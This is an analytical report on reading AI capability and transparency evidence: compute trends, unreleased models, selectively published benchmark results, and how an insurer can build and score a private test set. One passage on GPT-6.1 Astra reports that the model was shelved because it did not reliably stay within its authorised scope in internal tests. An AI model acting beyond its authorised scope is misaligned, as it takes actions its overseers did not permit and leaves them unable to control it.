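Data-centre evidence is most useful for comparing sites and following construction. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A public body could use this evidence to judge how large the biggest training runs might become, even before any developer announces one.

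Satellite images can't show what a data center's chips are doing, because the building looks the same from above whether its owner is training a model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions. A permit describes what a company is allowed to build, which can be more than it ends up switching on. The size of one site doesn't limit the size of a training run either. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, has said that the company had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one was big enough.

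### Why more compute doesn't always mean a better model

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The exact amounts are uncertain, but it is easier to establish which model used more.

Before the first reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training much more effective, and Epoch AI estimates that they let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match that model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.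 Epoch AI cautions that the estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could presumably have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on large models are slow and Anthropic was ahead in coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as "a big disaster" and as worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

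Ranking OpenAI's models by estimated training compute in 2025 would therefore have put the wrong one first. The same mistake was possible when comparing models from different companies. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year.

Compute is still a reasonable guide to how much a developer is investing and, over several years, to where capabilities are heading, but testing is a better way to compare two particular models. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the trend of rising training compute, since developers can't keep multiplying post-training compute without eventually multiplying the whole budget. It also thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

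### Models the public can't use

Developers sometimes offer a model only to selected customers, so other outsiders can't test it. Google did this at first with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Outsiders also can't test a company's unreleased models, and the best of these may be ahead of anything on sale.

In other cases everyone can use the model, but filters block some of its abilities. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity risk and that OpenAI tightened its filters for dangerous requests. An insurer still needs results from testers with fewer restrictions, because criminals may bypass the filters or get a similar model elsewhere.

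The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a release decision can distort the public record. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but cancelled after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The public therefore saw no new Astra for 75 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although OpenAI had one for at least the last 50 of those days.

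On a chart of public models, this pause in releases looks like a pause in progress. The effect on a long-term trend is small, since 75 days at 14 points a year is about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the margin of error for one recent model. It could matter a lot to someone judging from a single quarter whether progress has slowed. The delay doesn't show how far ahead OpenAI was, because a shelved model isn't necessarily a more capable one.

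In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the results include one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

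This is unusually good evidence about an unreleased model. Anyone can check the Lean proofs without asking OpenAI for access, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the result is new. But the 722 manuscripts show only the model's successes. To calculate and interpret a success rate, outsiders would need to know how many problems the model attempted, how much computing power it used and how much help it got from mathematicians. The model would be far more reliable if it had attempted 1,000 problems than if it had attempted 100,000.

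A release log can list these models on a separate sheet, with the date and nature of the first public evidence and the release date, if there is one. After a year or two, the dates will give a minimum for how long the public waits for a release. They can't give the true delay, because some models will never leave any evidence outside the company.

### Developers' own measures of AI-led research

The gap between internal and public models could widen if AI speeds up the work of building the next model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). People still supervise the work that Anthropic counts as led by Claude.

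Anthropic used its own Claude models to make the ratings. Rating so much work by hand would take a long time, but Claude may be too generous or too strict about its own work. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, part of the rise could come from that change. A developer could address both problems by having the same model rate both months and having people re-rate a random sample.

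Even if the ratings are right, the 26% is easy to misread as a measure of speed. Suppose Claude's quarter of the work took no time at all and the other 74% took as long as before. Research would then go

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx1.35$$

times as fast, and less if people spend time checking the results. The share can also rise without replacing any human work. If researchers do 100 units of work as before and Claude adds 35 units of experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, Claude's share is 26%. How much those extra experiments are worth is a separate question, which the percentage doesn't answer.

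OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model to reach its "high" level for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

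Nobody outside these companies has published a check of either measure. METR examined a related question, how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but readers can't use its report to test the 26% because of the redactions. Both measures get a D under the grading system used for benchmark scores. They also can't be compared with each other, because Anthropic reports a share of its work and OpenAI reports a type of task.

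The rise at Anthropic is probably real. An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be explained by slightly generous ratings, and METR's tests and OpenAI's task data also show models handling longer work. The size of the rise is much less certain. In November, Epoch AI tested six public models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Anthropic's work may suit AI better than Epoch's, or its internal models may be stronger. An evaluator with METR's access could check the 26% figure by rating a random sample of Anthropic's tasks before seeing Claude's ratings.

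## Reading capability and disclosure together

Capability scores and transparency scores are linked because developers supply much of the evidence for both. When a developer stops publishing its weaker test results, its transparency score falls and its published capability score can rise, even if the model is no better. An organisation that tracks both scores should read them together and trust a developer's capability scores less when its disclosure falls.

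### How missing results raise published scores

If a test result is missing for a harmless reason, such as nobody having had time to run the test, the average of the remaining results is still a fair estimate. But a developer that sees its results before choosing which to publish will be tempted to leave out the low ones. Statisticians call such results "missing not at random" because the chance that a result is missing depends on the result itself.

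In this invented example, a developer published all ten results for last year's model but only the best five for the new one:

| Test | Last year's model | New model | Published for the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62 | 78 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 58 | 74 | Yes |
| Science | 64 | 71 | Yes |
| Long documents | 61 | 68 | Yes |
| Following instructions | 59 | 66 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | 66 | 55 | No |
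| Refusing harmful requests | 63 | 54 | No |
| Legal questions | 60 | 52 | No |
| Financial analysis | 55 | 50 | No |
| Less common languages | 52 | 48 | No |
| **Average of all ten** | **60.0** | **61.6** | |
| **Average of the published five** | **60.8** | **71.4** | |

The real gain is 1.6 points, but a reader who compares the published average with last year's full average sees a gain of 11.4. Comparing the two models on the same five tests only lowers the apparent gain to 10.6 points, because the developer has in effect picked the tests on which its model improved.

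A reader who knows that the developer ran ten tests can at least set limits on the true average. If the developer published its best five results, none of the missing ones can be above 66, the lowest published score. The true average must then lie between 35.7 and 68.7, so the published average of 71.4 is too high. The number of tests run is therefore one of the more useful things to ask a supplier about.

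Selecting the best results raises the average even when a model has no real strengths or weaknesses. If ten results differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best five will be about 7 points too high on average.

#### Gaps in composite indices

A composite index can pass the bias on. In its guide to interpreting the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI counts 1,123 evaluations of 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 5,733 possible combinations. Most of the gaps are probably harmless, since few people run new benchmarks on old models. But the statistical model behind the index fits only the available scores, some of which come from developers.

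Inverting the slope formula for the index shows roughly how much this could matter. If a model's published scores are too high by $\Delta s$, its estimated capability is too high by about

$$\Delta C\approx\frac{\Delta s}{\alpha_b\,s(1-s)}$$

For scores around 50% on benchmarks with a slope of 3, overstating them by 10 percentage points raises the estimate by 0.13 units, or about 3 points on the public scale. That is equivalent to nearly three months of progress at the frontier. The bias should be smaller for models that Epoch tests itself.

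Developers can also choose which settings to report. Epoch AI's guide lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended reasoning and at 142.5 with a large reasoning budget. A company that published only the second figure, without stating the setting, would gain more than 4 points.

The transparency average leaves out ten of the 23 companies that the index team approached in 2025. If those companies are more secretive than the rest, the average of 41 is too high.

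### Are the most capable models the least transparent?

Stanford's announcement of its 2026 AI Index, as reposted in MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report*, claims that "Today's most capable modern models are now among the least transparent." One way to test this is to pair each company's 2025 transparency score with the ECI score of the same flagship model. Epoch AI has scores for eight of the 13 flagships in a single edition of its index:

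| Company and model | Transparency (rank) | ECI (rank) | 90% interval for ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 46 (1) | 143.1 (3) | 139.8–145.1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 (2) | 144.0 (2) | 141.1–146.3 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 (3) | 146.8 (1) | 143.9–148.9 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 (4) | 139.33 (5) | 135.2–141.2 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 31 (5) | 132.7 (8) | 122.8–134.7 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | 26 (6) | 139.34 (4) | 133.6–141.5 |
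| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 (7) | 134.9 (7) | 125.6–136.5 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 (8) | 138.7 (6) | 134.5–140.6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times26}{8\times63}\approx0.69$$

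Among these eight, the more capable models tended to come from the more transparent companies, the opposite of the claim. Using a different edition or model version makes little difference. A later Epoch AI edition puts o3 at 147.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, which leaves their ranks unchanged. Using the May version of Gemini, or swapping the nearly tied DeepSeek and Alibaba models, gives a correlation between 0.71 and 0.76.

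#### What eight companies can show

Eight companies are too few to establish a link. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.94, and it is probably too narrow because its calculation assumes the companies are independent. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Alibaba and DeepSeek on 88.

The missing companies are a bigger problem. Epoch's table has no scores for the flagships of IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon or Midjourney, and the first three are the most transparent companies in the index. Midjourney's absence is unsurprising because it makes an image model. As for the others, Epoch prioritises frontier models and its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier", according to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch also normally leaves out models with fewer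 than four scores on the benchmarks it uses.

A model is therefore more likely to be missing if it is far from the frontier. IBM, the top scorer for transparency, is the clearest case, since its Granite models are small. If we assume that the four missing language models tie for last place in capability, behind the eight in the table, the correlation across the 12 companies is −0.36, which supports the claim. But chance could easily produce that figure, because with 12 companies a correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

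The result changes sign depending on what we assume about four missing models, so the total scores neither confirm nor refute the AI Index claim.

#### The answer depends on the topic

The claim does better on some topics than on others. This table compares the three most capable developers in the sample (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) with the other five, using the average share of points on six of the index's topics:

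| Topic | Three most capable | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 0% | 12% |
| Compute | 4% | 18% |
| Basic information about the model | 8% | 45% |
| Risks | 47% | 8% |
| Safeguards in the model | 67% | 8% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 14% |

The developers of the most capable models disclosed less about how they built them and far more about risks and safeguards. Open weights probably explain much of the gap in basic information, because anyone who downloads a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta can see its size and architecture. For this sample, the AI Index claim looks right about data, compute and design. Researchers trying to explain why models improve should take it seriously, but it would mislead an insurer that mainly reads risk results.

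This pattern isn't visible in the total scores, because high marks on some topics offset low marks on others. Most of the large developers rank near the middle on total score. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rank between fourth and ninth of the 13 companies, and all five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit on AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. xAI, which isn't a member, shares last place with Midjourney.

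Following companies over time misleadingly makes the support for the claim look stronger, because nearly every developer's models improve from year to year and anything that falls over the same period will appear to move against capability. Between the models that the index scored in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI gained 21 points on the ECI and lost 14 on transparency, while Meta gained 19 and lost 29. However, IBM's transparency score rose by 31 points in the same year.

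### Published attempts to measure both

The closest published attempt to measure capability and disclosure together comes from Artificial Analysis (2025), which launched an Openness Index in December 2025 and suggests using it with its Intelligence Index. Its chart plots the two scores against each other and labels one corner the "most attractive quadrant".

The openness score includes up to six points for availability, meaning access to the model and the terms of its licence, and up to 12 for transparency about training, including the methods, data and code. Artificial Analysis converts the total out of 18 to a scale of 100, on which Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scores 67 (12 points).

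The chart shows both scores separately, which is better than merging them. But the openness score itself combines availability and transparency, which buyers may need to consider separately. A model with six points for availability and two for transparency scores 44, the same as a model with none for availability and eight for transparency. The law partner, who will use the model over the internet, would learn more from the second. The transparency points also concern training, so she can't use them to check whether a developer published its risk results or stopped reporting half its benchmarks.

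Under Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, an updated model gets credit only for disclosures that explicitly concern the new release, although the developer can declare which parts are unchanged. This rule is worth copying because without it, a developer could publish one detailed report and keep getting credit for it through several undocumented updates.

### The trouble with a single ratio

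Dividing transparency by capability is not a reliable way to compare how much companies disclose for the power of their models, because the result depends on where the capability scale starts, and that is arbitrary. On Epoch's public scale, o3 has 146.8 points and Llama 4 Maverick has 132.7. This puts OpenAI slightly ahead, with 0.238 transparency points per capability point to Meta's 0.234. In the units of the research paper behind that scale, the same two models have capabilities of about 2.5 and 1.9, which puts Meta ahead, with 16.1 to OpenAI's 13.9.

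Subtracting one score from the other still requires someone to decide how many points of capability equal one point of transparency.

A ratio of transparency to capability also doesn't show which score changed. Suppose a developer scores 40 for transparency and 150 for capability. If its next model reaches 165 and it discloses as much as before, the ratio falls by 9%. It falls by the same amount if capability stays at 150 and transparency drops to 36.4. The organisation may want to adopt the new model in the first case, but in the second it should ask the developer about the missing information.

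For boards and ministers, a recommendation such as "don't upgrade yet", with the separate capability and disclosure scores beneath it, would be more useful than a ratio of the two, even though they often want a single number.

### A panel by developer and release

The alternative is a panel with one row for each main release and separate columns for capability, verification and disclosure. The capability column holds a score, its interval and the edition of the index. The verification column holds a grade, from A to D, for the capability result that matters most to the organisation.

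For disclosure, the panel can count how many of eight fields in the release log (all except the release date and later edits) are coded "Full". Because the count weights these fields equally, the panel should also carry over the log's notes on facts that appeared or disappeared since the last release.

Another column records how many of the tests published for the previous release have a new result from anyone. This count is the best safeguard against the problem in the invented table, where it would have been five out of ten.

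#### Deciding what counts as a change

Capability is rising if the gain is larger than the uncertainty in the two scores:

$$C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}}>\sqrt{l_{\text{new}}^2+u_{\text{old}}^2}$$

Here $l_{\text{new}}$ is the distance from the new score to the bottom of its interval, and $u_{\text{old}}$ is the distance from the old score to the top of its interval. Any other result counts as flat. If both distances are 3 points, the gain has to exceed 4.2 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly four months to improve that much. A quarterly review should therefore compare each new model with one that is at least six months older.

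Disclosure is falling if more fields lose the code "Full" than gain it, or if fewer than three quarters of the earlier tests have a new result. It is rising if more fields gain "Full" than lose it and at least three quarters of the earlier tests have a new result. If neither applies, the organisation can judge the release on capability alone.

#### Widening the interval

When disclosure falls, the organisation should also trust the capability score less. This rule applies to scores that depend mainly on the developer's own results:

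1. Lower the bottom of the interval by $6q$ ECI points, where $q$ is the share of the earlier tests without a new result.
2. Lower it by another 4 points if the developer doesn't state the effort setting.
3. Leave the top of the interval where it is.

The numbers are rough. The 6 comes from the calculation above, in which publishing the better half of the results added about 3 points, and the 4 comes from the two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An organisation that uses another index will need different numbers, and it should set them before it sees the results.

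A developer that wants its model to look good will mostly leave out low scores, so only the bottom of the interval should move down. For dangerous capabilities such as hacking, a developer may instead prefer not to publish evidence that its model is very good. In that case, a public body or an insurer should raise the top of the interval and leave the bottom unchanged.

Losing a training compute figure reduces transparency, but it doesn't widen the interval, because it doesn't change how well the model did on the tests.

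#### Four combinations

| | Disclosure rising | Disclosure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rising** | Repeat the organisation's own tests, then adopt the model if it passes | Treat the gain as unconfirmed, ask for the missing results, and don't extend the model to new work yet |
| **Capability flat** | Check whether fuller reporting is hiding a gain, and keep the model for work it already does well | Compare other suppliers, and check whether the missing results hide a decline |

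When both are rising, the decision is easy, as long as the model passes the organisation's own tests.

Rising capability with falling disclosure is probably the hardest combination to judge, because the gain may be real. Refusing every such model would rule out some of the best ones. But a short delay before adopting one does little harm, and an independent evaluation published in the meantime might show whether the gain is real.

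When a developer discloses more while capability stays flat, capability can appear to fall. If the developer in the invented example published all ten results for an equally good model next year, its published average would drop from 71.4 to 61.6. A buyer who penalized the developer for that drop would discourage honest reporting.

If capability is flat and disclosure is falling, the supplier is offering less evidence and no visible improvement.

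### A quarterly review of two developers

Suppose the law partner reviews two suppliers, Alder and Birch, in November. The suppliers and their figures are invented. Both capability scores depend mainly on the developers' own results.

| | Alder, April | Alder, October | Birch, May | Birch, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI and published interval | 158 (155–161) | 163 (160–166) | 155 (152–158) | 156 (153–159) |
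| Verification grade | C | D | C | B |
| Log fields coded "Full" | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Earlier tests with a new result | – | 6 of 12 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Effort setting stated? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interval after widening | 155–161 | 153–166 | 152–158 | 153–159 |

On the published figures, Alder's gain of 5 points exceeds the required 4.2, so its capability is rising. But Alder is disclosing less. It has stopped publishing its test methods and known limitations, and half of its earlier tests have no new result.

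The partner then widens the interval by lowering the bottom from 160 to 153, subtracting 3 points for the missing tests and 4 for the missing effort setting. The new model would now need a gain of 10.4 points to count as an improvement, so a gain of 5 isn't enough for her to pay more.

She asks Alder for the effort setting and the six missing results. If Alder states the setting and five of the results appear, the required gain falls to 4.6 points, and the improvement would count again if the score stays at 163. Meanwhile, she keeps using the April version, if Alder still offers it, and tries the October version on her own contracts.

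Birch's gain of 1 point is too small to count, but its disclosure has improved. Birch now names its outside evaluators, reports their findings, and describes specific failures. She checks whether any of those failures involve long contracts. She has no need to hurry to upgrade, and she shouldn't mark Birch down for its flat score.

The review also changes how the two suppliers compare. On the published intervals, Alder's new model is clearly ahead of Birch's, at 160–166 against 153–159. Once widened, Alder's interval covers all of Birch's. Alder may still have the better model, but the partner has no good evidence for paying extra until Alder answers her questions or her own tests show a difference.

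## Building a private test set

An insurer that wants to know how well a model assesses its own claims has to test that itself, on tasks the model is unlikely to have seen. A private test set consists of tasks an organisation writes and keeps unpublished so that models are unlikely to have trained on them. Suppose an insurer receives 12,000 household claims a year. Model A drafts an assessment of each claim, a claims handler checks every draft, and a supplier now offers model B. (All figures for this insurer are invented.)

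Official guidance is better on running tests than on writing them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requests comments on a draft guide released in January 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, and it advises outside evaluators who use existing tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also still a draft, is closer to what the insurer needs because it introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

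### Naming the decision

The insurer has to decide whether to replace model A with model B. It would also like to check only a sample of claims under $2,000 instead of all of them. An average score is enough to choose between the models as long as a handler still reads every draft. Whether the insurer can check fewer claims depends on the worst errors, especially how often a model refuses a valid claim.

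Before testing either model, the insurer writes down which results would lead to which decision. It will switch if B's lead is larger than chance would easily explain. It will reduce the checks only if the model does at least as well as the handlers and wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of claims. The International Network considers this kind of preregistration best practice, and its version includes approving a draft of the report before anyone starts working with the model.

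The 1% limit on wrongful refusals sets a minimum size for the test. If a model makes no wrongful refusals in $n$ tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about $3/n$. That bound is 1.5% for 200 tasks, so the insurer would need about 300 tasks with no wrongful refusals to show that the model meets the limit.

In its January draft, NIST asks evaluators to document how they will use the results and which capability they are measuring (Smith 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Here the capability is assessing a household claim from its documents, which excludes phone calls, site visits and how well handlers spot a model's mistakes. If B makes fewer mistakes than A but they are harder to notice, the insurer could pay more claims wrongly. Smith reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks less effective in the draft for work that people and models do together,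 so the insurer would need a separate trial with its handlers to find out whether this happens.

### Choosing the files

The insurer draws 560 files at random from all the claims customers opened in one year, because staff asked for good test cases would suggest memorable claims, most of them strange. It picks a year that ended long enough ago for nearly all the disputes to be over, because a sample of quickly closed claims would be too easy. Senior assessors then add 40 difficult files.

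Each file has to look the way it did when a handler first assessed it. Otherwise a payment letter from three weeks later will reveal the answer. The insurer also replaces names, addresses and account numbers consistently throughout each file, since a model could reasonably treat two different addresses as a sign of fraud.

| Set | Files | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 5 | Trying out instructions by hand |
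| Tuning | 55 | The pilot, and adjusting prompts and scoring rules |
| Main test | 200 | The score that decides between models |
| Hard test | 40 | Early signs of progress, with a separate score |
| Reserve | 300 | Later replacements |

No file belongs to more than one set. The International Network says that tuning on the tasks used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes, because prompts that happen to suit those tasks make the model look better than it is.

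Of the 255 files in the tuning and main sets, 55 should be enough for finding unclear instructions during tuning, and the network says the absolute size of a tuning set usually matters more than its share. The network suggests 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point, but that would be a poor split here. A quarter of the 255 files is 64, and a 60% score on 64 files has a margin of error of 12 points.

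### Writing the scoring rules

A draft passes if it gives the right decision (pay, refuse or refer to a specialist), states any amount to within 5% of the correct figure and contains no invented facts. An empty or unreadable draft fails, because a handler would have to start again. A referral counts as right only where the answer key also has a referral, because otherwise a model could avoid wrongly refusing claims by referring them all.

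The payments the insurer made are a bad answer key. If handlers got one claim in five wrong that year, a perfect model would score only 80%. Two senior assessors therefore assess each file independently, without seeing the original decision, and a third settles any disagreement. Some claims will have two defensible answers. Dropping these files would make the test easier than the real work, so the key lists both answers as correct and includes a count of such claims.

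### Testing the staff

A score of 60% might be poor or excellent, depending on how well people do on the same files. Ten experienced handlers each assess 40 of the 200 main files, so each file gets two attempts. No handler gets a claim they worked on before. They see the same documents as the models, and the same rules apply to their answers.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, how they recruited them, and how the human test differed from the model's, since such differences can distort the comparison. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the people who attempted one group of six tasks could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. If the insurer's handlers can consult model A, their scores will partly reflect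 the model's abilities.

Motivation seems to make a small difference. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilots and found higher accuracy with incentives for correct answers in 19 of 27 comparisons. Handlers who rush through test files at the end of a shift will probably do worse than they would on real claims, so the insurer should give them normal working time.

Someone also has to decide which attempts count towards the average time. Like METR, *Think Fast* (2026) counted only correct attempts, which left 495 of 733. But the insurer pays for wrong assessments too, so it should record the average time for all attempts as well as for the correct ones.

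Suppose the handlers pass 78% of the files and take 35 minutes on average. If their ten individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error on the 78% is almost 6 points. A model's score of 80% would therefore not be enough to show that it has overtaken the insurer's staff.

### Scoring by people, programs and models

#### People

Human scorers are best for the parts that need judgement, such as whether a letter explains a refusal clearly to the customer. They shouldn't know which model wrote a letter, and it helps to mix in some letters by handlers.

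Suppose two scorers read the same 100 letters. One passes 64, the other passes 56, and they agree on 88. Cohen's kappa is about 0.75, as good as the transparency index's scorers achieved, but the same scorer was more lenient in 10 of the 12 disagreements. If the lenient scorer read all of B's letters and the stricter one read all of A's, B would gain about 8 points even if its letters were no better. The insurer should compare the scorers' pass rates as well as kappa, and divide each model's letters evenly between them.

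#### Programs

A program can check the decision and the amount, and it applies the same rule every time, but the rule may be faulty. For example, the program might fail a correct draft because the model wrote "1,250 dollars" instead of a bare number. If only one of the models writes amounts that way, the comparison is biased against it.

To find such errors, a handler rereads 50 drafts the program passed and 50 it failed. If the handler finds no mistakes in a group of 50, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 6%, by the same $3/n$ rule.

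The International Network also warns that automatic scoring pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. If the insurer dropped the customer letters for this reason and tested only decisions and amounts, its test would miss the part of the job where models may well be weakest, since models did worse on work that calls for judgement in METR's newer tasks.

#### Other models

Evaluators increasingly use a language model to score another model's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* how a judge's mistakes distort the score. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the letters that people would pass (its sensitivity, $q_1$) and fails 70% of those that people would fail (its specificity, $q_0$). If people would pass 60% of the letters, the judge passes $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3=66\%$, so the score is 6 points too high.

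If the insurer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the judge's pass rate $\hat p$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.66+0.7-1}{0.7+0.9-1}=0.60$$

The denominator of 0.6 here also means that a real 6-point gap between two models would shrink to 3.6 points in the judge's scores and be harder to detect.

The insurer can learn the judge's error rates only by having people score some letters, and those people could score the test letters instead. Suppose they score 200 extra letters, half good and half bad, to calibrate this judge. The corrected 60% then has a margin of error of about 14 points if the judge scores 200 test letters, and about 8 points even if it scores an unlimited number. If the same people had scored the 200 test letters themselves, the margin would have been 6.8 points.

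Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when calibrating a judge can beat human scoring with the same number of human labels. It implies that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be correct at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The insurer should have people score the letters for a test of 200 files, and use the judge only for large volumes.

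The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the calibration letters as on the test letters. This assumption may not hold if B's letters are longer or smoother than A's, so the insurer should calibrate the judge on letters from both models.

The examples in the judge's instructions can also bias its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the mix of accepted and rejected examples. Showing mostly accepted examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equally strong tilt towards rejected examples had no comparable effect. Using equal numbers of both removed the inflation, though the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. The paper also recommends averaging results over at least four selections of examples. It tested only judges that accept or reject answers, so judges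 that give marks out of ten may behave differently.

### Piloting the test and leaving room for better models

The insurer first runs both models on the trial and tuning files, starting with a handful. Someone reads the transcripts, especially those of failed attempts. A scanned invoice that neither model could open is a fault in the test, and so is a rule that two scorers interpret differently. The pilot also shows roughly how often one model passes a file that the other fails, which determines how many tasks the comparison needs.

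If the better model already passes more than 80% of the pilot files, the main test will soon need replacing, as a public benchmark would. The 40 hard files are there for that reason. But senior assessors may not be good at picking files that are hard for models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement of a statistical report, describes testing 22 models on a science benchmark. How hard the question writers thought a question was had little to do with how hard it was for the models.

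The comparison is fairer if the insurer chooses hard files by features such as length or conflicting documents, and checks their difficulty with a model it isn't considering. Picking the files that A failed in the pilot would be unfair to A, because A would start with a score of zero on those files while B got a fresh chance at each.

### Keeping the tasks secret

#### What the provider keeps

The API provider receives every task, so before the first run the insurer should check the provider's terms for whether it may train on requests, how long it stores them, and who can read them. A provider that promises not to train on requests may still keep them for a while to investigate misuse. Terms can also differ between a company's business API and its consumer app, so a file that one handler pastes into a personal chat account may not have the protections the insurer checked for. Since the tasks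 are customers' claims, the insurer has to settle these privacy questions even if it doesn't mind losing the test.

Several companies may offer the same model. The International Network notes that they can differ in how long they retain data and how well the model works, because some store its weights less precisely or accept shorter inputs. The insurer should test the service it plans to use, since a strict retention policy at one provider is little help if the insurer will buy from another.

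The answer key can stay on the insurer's own machines, because the scoring program can run there. A model that acts as judge usually needs the key or a scoring guide, so there is good reason to use an open-weight model that runs locally. A model being tested could put details of a file into a search query, so web search should be off during the test unless handlers will use it in practice.

#### Replacing tasks

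The insurer keeps the 300 reserve files away from every model until it needs them. Nobody has to write answer keys for them before then, which saves a lot of work if the claims process changes.

Each year the insurer retires 100 of the 200 main tasks, chosen at random, and replaces them with random files from the reserve. It then tops up the reserve with recent claims, since policy wording and repair prices change. Every edition of the test needs a version number, and every stored result should include it.

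The 100 tasks that stay are anchor tasks, which link the old version to the new one. Suppose A scored 60% on version 1 and 55% on version 2, and a new model, C, scores 64% on version 2. C is 9 points ahead of A. Comparing C's 64% with A's old 60% would show a lead of only 4 points, because version 2 is harder.

Rerunning A on version 2 is the simplest way to connect the two, but the developer may have withdrawn A by then. If so, the insurer can still compare C's results on the 100 anchors with A's stored results on the same files. With half as many tasks, the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide.

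Anchors are also the tasks most likely to have leaked, because they have been in use longest. If A is still available, the insurer can check whether C's lead over A is much larger on the anchors than on the new tasks. This check catches only serious leaks, because with 100 tasks in each group, a difference of up to about 13 points could easily be chance.

### What 200 tasks can show

Model A passes 120 of the 200 files. The standard error of a score $\hat p$ on $n$ independent tasks is

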